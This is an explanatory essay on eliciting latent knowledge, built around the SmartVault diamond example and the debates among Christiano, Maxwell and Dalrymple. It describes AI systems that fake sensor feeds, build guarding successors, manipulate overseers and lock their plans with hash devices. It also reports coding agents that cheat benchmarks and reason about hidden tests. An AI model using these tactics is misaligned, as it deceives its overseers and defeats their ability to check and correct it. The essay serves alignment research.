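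The three people who wrote the ELK report all replied. Ajeya Cotra said that they were setting aside strange worlds, except that the reporter should still say the diamond is gone if a robber takes it using technology no person could follow, because people understand that outcome. Mark Xu wanted the reporter to answer questions about the diamond however alien the world became. He expected that the world might get stranger much faster than people could learn to understand it. People could then use clear answers to simple questions to reward AI systems for keeping people's immediate surroundings understandable, which would give people time to think.

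Christiano agreed that Kumar's distinction was real but applied it to particular questions instead of whole worlds. If a normal room is next to a crazy one, questions about the normal room are still easy. He added that in reality the clear and unclear parts would be much more mixed together.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried about this mixing. What counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and an optimizer may search for cases where the details of their thinking matter. For example, a plan might turn people into something halfway between a person and an automaton, and score well because the reporter still classifies them as people.

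The ELK report gives a partial answer. Christiano and colleagues argue that in a future that is going well, nobody should have to wonder whether people are alive and healthy. If that becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong, so an overseer can treat an unclear answer as a "no". This rule would exclude some good futures in which people change in unfamiliar ways, at least until others understand the changes. The rule also works only if the reporter reports that a case is unclear instead of answering "yes".

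### Whether it matters if nobody can tell

One commenter raised a more basic objection with Christiano. If people can never tell a tampered result from a real one, and nobody has damaged their sanity, it isn't obvious that the tampered result is worse. It might be easier to protect people's judgement and keep some extra sensors in reserve than to solve ELK in general.

Christiano replied that this was, in a sense, exactly the plan, and why narrow elicitation might be enough. But he said some tampering would still matter, because there have to be real, happy people working out what to do, in conditions they believe help them do it, and not just camera footage of such people.

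The people have to be real because Christiano and colleagues' plan in the ELK report gives them a task. Today's overseer decides whom to trust next, usually a version of themselves from the near future, rather than judging the distant future, which may involve questions that nobody understands yet. They might compare who they will be tomorrow if the AI system locks the door with who they will be if it doesn't. If one of these future selves missed a meal, the overseer would probably choose the other. The person they choose then makes the same kind of choice, and so on, until someone has learned enough to judge the distant future.

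If automata replace the people at any point, the rest of the process is worthless, because automata will approve of whatever their maker wants. Such a replacement could easily stay undiscovered forever, since the people who might have discovered it are gone. The objection depends on people still being there with their judgement intact, so it doesn't apply to this case.

It does apply if everyone is still there and thinking clearly but is wrong about something else. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a reason to care about these cases too. Suppose an AI system asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one, there is a genocide in a country that the news rarely covers. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures, so they rank that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. In other worlds they do notice mass graves, usually in pictures of news reports,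 and rank those worlds low. The system might then learn that they want genocides to stay out of the news.

In Wentworth's model, a person's values are a function $u(X)$, where $X$ stands for things they infer but don't observe, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. They can only act on their estimate, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, but they want $u(X)$ itself to be high. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope the friend is living a happy life, even though they will never find out. Lang and colleagues' $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ differ in the same way as $u(X)$ and $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$.

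The objection fails as a general claim, because the victims of a hidden genocide suffer whether or not the overseer hears of it. It is more convincing for things that people want only for the experience. Someone who just enjoys looking at a diamond loses nothing if a thief swaps it for a perfect fake, but if she inherited the diamond from her grandmother, she does lose something, even if she never finds out.

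Asking people to rank the system's actions instead of pictures wouldn't solve the problem. They would have to predict what each action leads to, and some actions may involve concepts they don't have, as genetic engineering would have for people centuries ago. People's behavior doesn't reveal all their values either. Many people care about the happiness of strangers their actions will never affect, so their choices don't show how much they care. A harm to those strangers could therefore be missing both from the footage and from any values an AI system learned by watching people.

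Wentworth is mainly concerned that it's hard to say what people's values refer to. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien could recognize, because studying one tree reveals something about others. The word "ghost" probably refers to nothing, so it isn't clear what an AI system should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Latent variables are quantities that someone infers but doesn't observe. ELK has the same difficulty because it also involves questions about latent variables, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes as hidden from the person who interacts with the AI system.

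Christiano and colleagues discuss a case between trees and ghosts, in which people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI system has information about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at the same party, the system should report that there was miasma, because something real causes the pattern people use that word to describe. But if a poisoner got hold of the guest list and made all ten ill, it should report that there wasn't. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of ELK, because the concept is too vague. The concepts they rely on, such as whether someone is alive, are much closer to "tree".

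### Manipulation that looks like chance

Bob's random 7 is harmless because nothing depends on it. But people also attribute many important events to chance, such as whom they happen to meet or which advertisements they see. Someone who could choose these events could change what a person wants without replacing anyone or faking any footage. Christiano and colleagues call this subtle manipulation and accept that narrow elicitation won't detect it. The person affected can't tell a plan that works for reasons they can't understand from chance.

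The main example is a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. The viewer can review how they came to this view and find nothing wrong. An AI system that relies on the viewer's later opinion will conclude that it should help.

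Someone can detect the manipulation only by comparing this future with others that could have happened. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer had no strong preference about which one they would see. In almost all possible futures, they would later think a world full of paperclips was bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose averaging over futures that look equally good in advance.

Suppose 1,000 possible advertisements all look equally harmless. After 999 of them, the viewer would rate a plan to fill the world with paperclips at −100. After the marketer's advertisement, they would rate it at 100. If the AI system uses only the rating from the future that actually happens, the plan scores 100. If it averages the ratings over all 1,000 advertisements, the plan scores −99.8, even if nobody knows how the marketer's advertisement works or that it was manipulative.

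This relies on manipulation being rare. Manipulation normally happens only because someone has selected an action very carefully, so most of the alternatives don't have the same effect. The AI system also has to predict what the viewer would have thought after each of the other advertisements. That is fairly easy if the system is choosing between its own actions, because it already has to predict what each one leads to. It is harder if another agent made the choice, because the system then has to work out what else that agent could have done. Christiano and colleagues think this might be an open problem even if someone solves narrow ELK.

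The AI system may also manipulate people itself. To give future people more options, it might have to earn money in a competitive economy, and making those people feel content could be much easier. As with the installer, faking success is easier than a difficult honest attempt, but here the system changes the people who give the scores. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting people from a different possible future judge the result, so that making the people in one future easier to please would not raise that future's score. They admit that this causes other complications, since the judges may not want the same things as the people whose lives they are judging.

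Averaging also has a problem, which the paper illustrates with air. Suppose that people can think properly only in an atmosphere close to the one they are adapted to. In most others they feel fine at first but go mad too gradually for an outside observer to notice. If the AI system considers 1,000 atmospheres and people stay sane in only 50, the mad people outnumber the sane ones by 19 to 1. A project that the mad rate at 100 and the sane at −100 would get an average score of 90. The normal atmosphere is unusual among the possibilities, just as the marketer's advertisement was. Averaging can't distinguish a rare condition that people need to think clearly from one that someone chose to mislead them.

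Christiano and colleagues would therefore let other arguments override the average, such as that one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They don't want to favour whatever would happen by default, because the default may include other people's attempts at manipulation. One way to combine these ideas would be to keep the air as it is and average over the advertisements. But that wouldn't help if most of the familiar options already push people in the same direction, as they might in a world with many skilled advertisers.

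They don't regard the atmosphere as an alignment problem in itself. Any fast technological change could put people in unfamiliar conditions, and they expect slow, cautious change to be enough because no intelligent adversary is involved. That is reasonable if the air changes by accident. But an optimizer that benefits from people's approval might choose an atmosphere for the same reason the marketer chose the advertisement, and the optimizer would then be an adversary.

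## Extra sensors, imagined sensors and later experiments

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is a sensible response to a system that can fool one, especially if the cameras film each other, which makes it hard to tamper with all of them at once. But they don't want to rely on this, because it might fail against a system with sophisticated enough plans. They also think it would be needlessly dangerous if people had to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

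A new sensor $S$ turns the observations $O(h)$ into the pair $(O(h), S(h))$. Histories that already looked different still do, and some that looked the same now look different. So for a fixed set of histories, more sensors can only reduce the number of harms that look like success. They may not be able to reduce it to zero if an optimizer can look for plans that fool the new sensor too.

### Sensors held out of training

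John Maxwell made several proposals in response to the ELK report, including keeping some sensors secret. Suppose the SmartVault's owner hides a microphone in the ceiling. Nobody trains the predictor to forecast the microphone's recordings, but the people who label outcomes listen to them before labeling. If a thief drills through the wall while the camera shows a quiet room, the labelers hear the drill.

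Christiano replied in the Alignment Research Center follow-up post that training might find a better human simulator, one that predicts both the footage and the microphone's recording and outputs what a person would conclude from them. He doubts that this takes much more computation than the earlier simulator. The system might detect the microphone, or infer its location from where people have tended to put microphones in the past. It doesn't have to be right about which sensors exist, because it can include a predicted reading for any sensor that might be there.

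Using many hidden sensors helps only if the system's chances of finding each one are independent. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of 20 sensors, it will find all of them only 12 percent of the time. But if it learns about them from the purchase order, it will find all 20 at once.

In the comments under the Alignment Research Center post, Maxwell answered that the operators control what data the system gets. If all of its training data comes from before they installed the microphone, and they leave out records of their own past actions, the system is unlikely to learn a policy that accounts for the microphone.

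Maxwell also suggested a way to remove the incentive to fool the microphone. Developers train a scoring function on the actions, the footage and the recording, using examples where it can get the right answer only by relying on the recording over everything else. When they later use this function to choose plans, they always give it the same uneventful recording, so fooling the real microphone doesn't raise a plan's score. He called the idea half-baked. Because the function relies on a recording of a quiet room, a noisy theft doesn't lower a plan's score either. People would still have to listen to the real recording and act on it.

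If people retrain the system every time they hear a drill through the microphone, the microphone becomes part of the score, and training favours fakes that fool it too, as with later checks on the installer. A sensor stays held out only if people consult it rarely and abandon a design that fails instead of adjusting the design until it passes.

Developers of coding agents already use held-out sensors, in the form of tests that the agent can't see. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. It hides 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flags any program that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Agents often combined a genuine algorithm with cheating, which let them pass many of the hidden tests. Language models that judged the solutions were much better than the hidden tests at detecting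 the cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing a hidden test doesn't prove cheating, since a bug can make a program fail even when the agent didn't cheat.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "evaluator-aware patching" as a behaviour of coding agents, in which an agent reasons about hidden tests or the grading software when deciding on its final change. One agent reasoned about conditions under which the grading software would skip some of the tests. This supports Christiano's assumption that a system can work out that hidden checks exist, but such reasoning is much less than predicting what each check will show.

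Extra sensors are most useful against partial tampering, because if the tampering affects only three of four sensors, the four readings conflict. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four text datasets for the harder case where every measurement looks good. The task is to tell whether the desired outcome happened or the measurements were all false, using reliable labels only from situations simple enough for people to understand.

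### Readings from sensors nobody built

Maxwell next proposed that developers install real sensors in randomly chosen places and train a model, which Christiano calls Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They would then ask it to predict the readings of sensors they never installed. People could study hundreds of these predicted readings, and the system couldn't have tampered with the sensors because they don't exist.

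But every sensor in the training data existed, so the data doesn't determine what Predict+ does with a description of a sensor that doesn't exist. If the model has enough information to infer that the sensor isn't there, it may predict what the dataset will contain when someone has entered a false description, which could be almost anything. Maxwell pointed out that this failure would at least be easy to notice, because people would see something like static instead of a reassuring picture.

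It is also unclear what the right answer would be. Suppose a burglar robs a house, and someone asks what a camera over the front door would have shown. If the burglar would have seen the camera and gone elsewhere, the correct answer is that it would have shown an ordinary evening, which doesn't help anyone find out whether there was a burglary.

Similarly, the vault's AI system might search for sensors and tamper with any it finds. If people had installed a second camera, the system would have rigged that one too, so, as Christiano notes in the Alignment Research Center post, it may be correct for Predict+ to report the rigged picture. Let $h$ be what actually happened and $h_S$ what would have happened if people had installed $S$. The answer to "what would $S$ have shown?" is $S(h_S)$, but people want to know $S(h)$, the reading that an undisturbed sensor would give of what actually happened.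 The two are the same if installing the sensor changes nothing else. They can differ when something in the vault reacts to sensors, which is when people most need the answer. If the system would find and tamper with every sensor, then $S(h_S)$ is reassuring for every $S$, and asking about more sensors doesn't help.

Maxwell's reply amounts to asking for $S(h)$ directly. People can ask about light and geometry instead of asking what a camera would see. For example, they can ask what a file would contain if light passing through a pinhole at certain coordinates fell on a plane at other coordinates, and someone saved the result in the format of a particular brand of camera. This question doesn't involve a camera that the system could find. Maxwell added that people seem to have little trouble with thought experiments like this.

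He also described training data that would favour this interpretation. In one example, a robot arm damages a microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps. Developers replace it with an identical new one and have someone walk beneath it. They then splice the two recordings together, with a signal to mark the tampering, and cut the replacement out of the video that the model receives. A model that predicts the damaged microphone's output predicts silence, so it has a higher loss on the spliced recording, which contains footsteps. Another example involves an imaginary X-ray sensor. Someone shows the nine of hearts to a camera and places the card face down on top of the deck, and developers write "nine of hearts" as the sensor's reading.

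Christiano replied in the Alignment Research Center comments that a model trained on such data might instead learn to predict the process that generated it. The X-ray reading came from someone who had seen the card. "The card on top" and "the card this person thinks is on top" are the same in every such example, but they differ if a magician secretly swaps the card. Asking what an ideal sensor would show therefore has the same problem as asking what is really going on.

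Christiano compared one of Maxwell's imaginary sensors to a strategy he and his colleagues had already considered, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what happened. Suppose people can think of a hundred ways to hack the camera, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, and training penalizes it. But a reporter that checks all hundred gets it right and does as well in training as the honest reporter. Those two reporters differ only when a hack relies on something no person knows, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt a computer's memory. Doctored data about imaginary sensors has the same gap, because it covers only tampering that its creators understood.

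Christiano agreed that one of Maxwell's suggestions, removing information about which sensors people have, made a real difference. A system that doesn't know what people can observe might have to assume that they observe everything. But it is hard to know a lot about human civilization without realizing that people can build microphones. A system could also still distinguish a microphone from an invisible camera that nothing can touch, because only the microphone fits with everything else it has learned about physics.

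In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on language models. They described the evaluator in each training prompt, and after training they described a better evaluator that they had never used. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for rejecting it and $s$ for accepting it, where $s$ measured how strongly the evaluator rewarded agreement. Training used values of $s$ from 0.5 to 1.5. When the prompt then described an evaluator with $s = 0$, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model whose prompts never described the evaluator. The method worked in six of the nine runs and failed in the other three.

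In the other experiment, Harris's team trained a model on responses with four different political slants, each labelled with its slant. Asking for an "unbiased" response, a label that never appeared in training, raised the share of even-handed responses to 64.8 percent, from 49.8 percent with no labels. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0 percent.

These results show that a model can sometimes extrapolate to a better evaluator than any it had in training. But in the addition experiment, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward whenever $s$ was below 1, so some of the training data rewarded honesty. People could also check every sum. It is a much bigger step to predict a sensor that would reveal a kind of tampering nobody has ever recognized.

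Friedl and colleagues prove that good behaviour in training can't guarantee that a model will take this step. Even if evaluators never make a mistake in training, it may produce an agent that predicts their judgements instead of reporting its own beliefs. This risk exists whenever there is at least one kind of situation outside training where evaluators would make a mistake, and the training method doesn't favour one agent over another that performs equally well in training. If evaluators do make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, a sufficiently capable agent is certain to end up predicting their judgements.

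Better tools can reduce the number of situations where evaluators go wrong. Astronomers first inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, one degree from its calculated position. But nobody was hiding Neptune, whereas an AI system may try to hide what it does. More data isn't always enough. In another example from Friedl's paper, a drone sends its laser measurements to a person who can see every data point but can't work out what shapes they represent.

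### Experiments designed to expose a fake

People could also investigate after the system has acted. They might ask another AI system to design an experiment that would show them they had misunderstood the situation. For example, it might help them build an X-ray machine that reveals an empty pedestal.

In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano objects that an experiment consists of actions and observations, and the vault's system may control both. It may have tampered with the instruments that record the result, in a way that no available action can repair. Or people may see something quite different from the experiment the AI system proposed. Using the same sensors and actuators that the vault's system relies on might help, since it can't disable those without disabling itself. But by then it may be acting through tools or copies of itself that it has built elsewhere. It could also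 hide information in an ordinary-looking video, so that its sensors remain useful to it but look innocent to people.

The most extreme case is an army of tiny machines that the system has secretly built. The machines take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes that look the same from the outside. A fake egg, for example, has a normal-looking shell. If someone picks it up, the machines make it feel as heavy as an egg, and if someone cracks it, they imitate the sound and quickly make a yolk, which didn't have to exist until then. The machines only have to produce the expected result of each test in time for the person to see it, so if they are fast enough, no number of tests will expose them. Replacing an egg may do little harm, but the machines could replace a person in the same way.

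Christiano claims only that this is possible. It is a counterexample only if people notice nothing suspicious while the system is building the machines. A sensor already in the room during construction has a better chance of detecting the machines than any later experiment.

Experiments can also produce false alarms. An AI system asked to find tampering might tamper with a working camera during the experiment and then present that tampering as evidence. If it can do this in any room, its evidence doesn't show whether anything was wrong beforehand. People could allow only experiments they fully understand, but those might not be good enough to expose a much more capable manipulator.

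### When the most thorough fake looks safest

The number of steps in an experiment might help distinguish real evidence from evidence the experiment created. Revealing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. People could therefore search for the shortest experiment that makes a room look tampered with, and suspect existing tampering if that experiment is very short.

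In Christiano's counterexample, if a system spends $10N + 100$ steps tampering with the sensors, undoing the tampering and revealing the problem takes $N$ steps. Even the simplest tampering takes 100 steps, so making something look wrong in an untouched room takes about 100 steps.

| State of the room | Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to make it look rigged |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 100, by tampering from scratch |
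| Rigged, $N = 10$ | 200 | 10, by undoing |
| Rigged, $N = 100$ | 1,100 | 100, by undoing |
| Rigged, $N = 150$ | 1,600 | 150, by undoing |

The test easily catches the quick fake, which takes only 10 steps to undo. Christiano writes that at $N = 100$, undoing takes longer than tampering from scratch, but by his formula the two are equal. At $N = 150$, undoing does take longer, so the most thoroughly rigged room looks safer than the untouched one.

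This assumes that creating new evidence is also harder in the rigged room, which is plausible because any new evidence would have to get past sensors that the system already controls. If it weren't harder, someone could make that room look suspicious in 100 steps as well, and the test would still fail because it would give the same result for both rooms.

The test does increase the number of steps that successful tampering takes. If people reject any room that they can make look rigged in fewer than 100 steps, a system needs at least 1,100 steps of tampering to pass, instead of 100. A search that discards every plan the test catches will then keep only the honest plans and the most thorough fakes. This holds only if the number of steps needed to undo a fake keeps rising. If it never went above 50, the test would catch every fake.

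### Which harms extra observation removes

Extra observation works best against harms that go unseen only because nobody checks. A hidden microphone or an occasional visit from a jeweller gives people some chance of finding them. Extra observation also works against harms that are hidden only during evaluation, if people use the new evidence to set or correct the score.

When a harm would otherwise stay hidden until it can't be undone, a sensor has to detect it early enough for people to act. A microphone that picks up the drill tonight might save the diamond, but an X-ray next year could only confirm that it is gone. Imagined sensors have an advantage here because people can look at the predicted readings before they let the system carry out its plan.

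Better instruments reduce the number of harms that no check could reveal, but they leave cases like the tiny machines, where whatever causes the harm also controls the checks. An imagined sensor could still expose these harms, because $S(h)$ has a definite answer even if the system would have found and rigged any real sensor. But to get that answer, people need a model that reports what it has inferred about the vault rather than what they would believe, so they would first have to solve ELK.

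## A permanently faked camera feed and how hard it is to reach

An AI system could defeat every later test of the vault without any tiny machines. It could disconnect the vault's camera and controls and connect both to a simulation. When the owner tries to turn the camera, the simulated view turns. When she tells a robot arm to pick up the diamond, a simulated arm picks up a simulated diamond. As long as she depends on those controls, her commands never reach the real vault, so they can't show her that it is empty.

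Most people in this debate accept that a camera feed could be permanently faked, but they disagree about how hard that outcome is to reach and whether a search for high scores would ever reach it.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied what an ideal agent does if it can rewrite its own inputs. The agent does this through what they call a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent and applies a function to everything the environment sends. At first the function changes nothing. But one part of each action acts on the world and the other programs the box, so the agent can replace what it observes with anything it can program.

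They compare four agents with unlimited computing power that differ in what they maximize. The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least $P$. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, because the agent can't earn more than 1 even if there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

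$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work would earn 0.9, this happens once the agent is about 91 percent sure of the box. If honest work would earn only 0.2, 56 percent is enough.

The goal-seeking agent also favors faster success, because it gets credit once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the credit halves with every step. Suppose the box can show success after 10 steps and real success takes 30. The agent then uses the box if it thinks the box has more than a one in $2^{20}$ chance of working, or about one in a million. If real success takes no longer than the fake, the box has no advantage.

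The prediction-seeking agent maximizes correct predictions of its own inputs, so it programs the box to produce an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box constantly, because it learns more from the outside world.

None of this shows that an agent would build a delusion box. In Ring and Orseau's setting, the box already exists, works immediately and takes only time to use. The agent also deceives itself, whereas in the vault the people are deceived. The reasoning still applies because the system's score depends on what those people see. The system can keep its own view of the real room, much as the reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward and still receives its other inputs.

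*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) responds to the delusion box by computing an agent's utility from its model of the environment instead of its observations. This helps only if the model still represents the difference between a diamond and a simulated one, and the people who define the utility can identify that difference.

### Equal scores and a narrow path

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, argued in a comment on the ELK report's announcement that a search would have no reason to find a tampered state. Christiano argued against this.

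Dalrymple had proposed a way to measure how far a situation is from anything a person would recognize. It compares a state in the predictor's model with a state in the person's model. An adversary chooses a series of actions, and both models predict what the camera will show after each one. The adversary scores points whenever the predictions differ, with later points counting for less. The distance between the two states is the highest score the adversary can get. If someone has put a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera, the adversary can turn the camera to make the predictions differ. The overseer could then be wary of any state that is far from every state in the person's model.

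Christiano's counterexample was a delusion box that simulates the person's own model of the vault. Whatever the adversary does, the camera shows exactly what the person would expect from a real diamond, so the distance is zero.

Dalrymple agreed that it would be zero but doubted that a system would end up there, because the scores were equal and the path was narrow. A search that chose plans at random would almost never find the simulation. A search that improved its plans a little at a time would have no rising scores to follow, because a half-finished simulation usually looks worse than an untouched room. A planner that can predict the finished result doesn't need rising scores along the way, but it still needs a reason to prefer that result.

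### When faking becomes cheaper

Christiano replied that the reason could be the effort required, since more ambitious tasks are harder to do but no harder to fake. As an illustration, suppose honest success at a task of difficulty $d$ takes $2d$ units of effort, and a lasting fake takes 150 units whatever the task. At $d = 50$, honest work takes 100 units, so faking makes no sense. The two take equal effort at $d = 75$. At $d = 100$, honest work takes 200 units, so a system that fakes the result saves 50.

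Dalrymple conceded the point for hard tasks, and agreed that they are more typical of what people would want from AI than the SmartVault is. Christiano added that guarding a diamond also gets harder as thieves get better. He didn't know whether some finite amount of effort would protect it from any thief, or whether that would be more or less than the effort of faking the footage.

The weakest part of the illustration is the assumption that faking always takes 150 units of effort. A fake camera feed takes the same effort whether the diamond is worth a thousand dollars or a billion, but a fake cure for cancer would have to convince doctors in thousands of hospitals. If faking takes $50 + 1.5d$, it becomes easier than honest work only above $d = 100$, and if it takes $50 + 2.5d$, it never does. However, a delusion box that controlled everything the overseer could observe would work for any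 task, so faking would never need more effort than building the box, though that might be far more than any system could manage. Christiano's argument then needs only the weaker assumption that honest work can take more effort than building the box.

Experiments support the idea that harder tasks lead to more cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five language models three puzzles (Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle) at five levels of difficulty. The harder versions allowed fewer guesses, added disks or shuffled the tiles more. In all three puzzles, a model could cheat by using a hidden solution or a bug in the game. Raising the difficulty shouldn't make these cheats any harder, so the experiment comes close to the situation Christiano described. In most combinations of model and puzzle, the cheating rate rose steadily with difficulty.

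More capable systems can do honest work with less effort, which raises the threshold above which faking is worthwhile. If the effort in the illustration fell from $2d$ to $d$, faking would be worthwhile only above $d = 150$. *EvilGenie* found that models which solve more of its problems generally cheat less, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks, as it would if the threshold had risen.

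Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and Stein (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found something similar inside three open-weight models. They used everyday stories without cheating to identify a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this signal rose over the turns before a model cheated. Moderately suppressing it made one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so poor prospects don't always lead to cheating.

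Raising the penalty for tampering can also remove the incentive entirely. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) computed the best policies for small puzzle environments in which an agent can tamper with its reward. The best policy involved no tampering once the penalty per use exceeded 0.0114 in one setting and 0.035 in another. Even with no penalty, the best policy tampered only once or twice and still completed the task.

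Cheating was easy in all these experiments, and it didn't have to stay hidden for long. The experiments support Christiano's claim about incentives, but they provide little evidence about how hard it would be to fake a camera feed permanently.

### How long an illusion can last

Dalrymple also argued that a simulated vault would be less stable than a real one. A flood or a curious electrician could break the illusion, and if the system's own inputs also came from the simulation, it wouldn't detect the threat in advance. An accurate predictor should therefore predict sudden, strange images more often for a simulated vault than for a real one, which would give people a way to tell the two apart.

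Christiano generally agreed and called tampering without any signal unrealistic. But a system that fakes only the owner's view can keep watching the real room. It can also build a successor AI system to guard the faked feed. Dalrymple had raised this possibility himself, as the only way he could see for a system to enter such a state without being harmed by its own blindness.

Ring and Orseau reached a similar idea through theoretical work. In a second version of their setting, the environment can alter the agent's code. The box already gives the best reinforcement-learning agent the maximum reward, so under simple conditions that agent behaves just like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Outside threats to an illusion can therefore give a system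 a reason to make the illusion secure, and don't necessarily discourage the system from creating it.

Christiano thought that delegation makes tampering harder to deal with but also gives people a possible way to investigate it. To rely on a successor, a system has to reason about what the successor will do. If it does so in detail, people could try to question it about the successor's reasoning, as they would about the vault.

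Whether a guarded fake could last forever depends on how the risk of exposure changes over time. Let $p_t$ be the probability that something exposes the fake in period $t$, given that nothing has exposed it before. The probability that it stays hidden for $n$ periods is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - p_t)$$

The table works this out for three invented patterns of risk.

| Risk of exposure | Still hidden after 100 periods | After a million periods | Forever |
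|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every period | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the period | 95% | 87% | 0 |
| 1% at first, then half as much each period | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If exposure is never certain in any single period, the fake has a positive chance of lasting forever exactly when the risks have a finite sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} p_t < \infty$$

An infinite sum rules out a permanent fake because $1 - p$ is never greater than $e^{-p}$. The chance of staying hidden for $n$ periods is therefore at most $e^{-(p_1 + \dots + p_n)}$, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, there is some period after which all the remaining risks add up to less than a half. The chance of exposure after that period is then less than a half, and the fake has a positive chance of staying hidden until then, so it has a positive chance of staying hidden forever.

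A low risk of exposure is therefore not enough to keep a fake hidden forever. If the chance of exposure is one in a million in every period, a fake has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million periods and no chance of lasting forever. Even a risk that keeps falling may not fall fast enough, as in the second row. In that case, though, the chance of exposure would take about $10^{30}$ periods to reach a half, so the guarantee of eventual exposure has little practical use. The sum also includes only periods in which someone could still discover the fake. If a fake outlasts everyone who could have exposed it, then for their purposes it has stayed hidden forever.

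Dalrymple's argument rules out permanent fakes only if threats to the illusion keep arising often enough. That seems likely if people keep inventing instruments and a successor has to anticipate all of them. It is less likely if the successor can influence what people build or investigate, and a system that had seized power might reduce the risk of exposure much faster.

Faking a camera feed can earn a system more reward than honest work even if the fake is far from permanent. Suppose a system earns 1 for each period that looks good and nothing after exposure. Over 100 periods, a fake with a constant 1 percent risk of exposure per period earns about 63 on average, while an honest system that succeeds half the time earns 50. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves each period, the fake earns about 98, so the system has a strong incentive to make the fake more durable. But it gains almost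 nothing from removing the remaining risk, which it would have to do to make the fake permanent.

### Looking for trouble along the way

Even if a finished fake looks perfect, the system may have to pass through states that don't. Dalrymple thought this would make it possible to reject the plan before the system carried it out.

Suppose the system spends 10,000 steps building a successor that will run the simulation, and only the last few steps specify what the camera should show. An adversary who took over just before those steps could quickly make the successor show something impossible, such as the pedestal floating through a wall. By Dalrymple's measure, the nearly finished state is therefore far from any normal vault. As the successor nears completion, the adversary needs fewer steps to reveal the problem, so the distance grows. It drops to zero only when the successor is running and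 resists changes.

In its post on counterexamples, the Alignment Research Center describes the general hope behind this argument, that covert tampering may resemble visible tampering. Someone who fakes a camera feed has to specify the picture, and the same steps with a slightly different specification would produce an obviously fake one. People could then reject the covert plan because it resembles the visible one, even if they didn't understand how either worked.

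Christiano questioned whether the nearly finished state would stand out, because a capable system might be able to tamper with the sensors from many ordinary states, in ways nobody understands. Dalrymple replied that the timing didn't matter. If a single action could turn an ordinary vault into a finished fake, another single action could produce impossible images. On this argument, the ordinary state was already dangerous, and the overseers should restrict what the system can do.

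Christiano worried that almost every state might be dangerous in this sense. The measure would then flag everything and would not help people tell whether tampering was under way. It would also flag situations unrelated to tampering that could lead to things people don't understand. Dalrymple accepted that this would rule out some useful tasks, but thought it much less restrictive than most proposals that penalize an AI system for its side effects. People could also study the unfamiliar situations and learn which were harmless.

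### Plans that break if anyone changes them

A plan might have no visible counterpart. Christiano's clearest example uses a hash, a short code computed from a longer sequence. Changing any part of the sequence gives an unrelated code, and with a good hash it is practically impossible to find another sequence that has the same code.

In the post on counterexamples, an AI system chooses its next 50,000 actions and computes their hash. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless the actions it takes match the hash. Suppose action 34,279 determines what the fake camera feed will show. Changing that action would produce an obviously false picture if the device weren't there, but the device cuts the power instead, and no tampering takes place. So no similar plan would reveal the tampering to an overseer.

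Dalrymple had anticipated this kind of trick with a version in which the system burns the hash of its successor's goal into a wall before building the successor, so that nobody can give the successor a different goal later. He suspected that such schemes never work, because someone could modify the unfinished successor to check a hash on the ceiling instead. He added that a scheme that did work would be valuable, since people could use it to protect an AI system's goals from tampering. Christiano answered that his own device constrains the system's actions instead of the successor's goal. Anyone who wanted to change the successor would have to act through the device, which would block the change.

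The system has to build the device first. If an overseer sees it installing something that will cut the system's power unless it follows a fixed script, the overseer has good reason to intervene. The plan is also unusually fragile, which an overseer could treat as a warning. Changing one action in an ordinary plan to move a box may leave the box in a slightly different place, but it doesn't normally make the whole plan fail.

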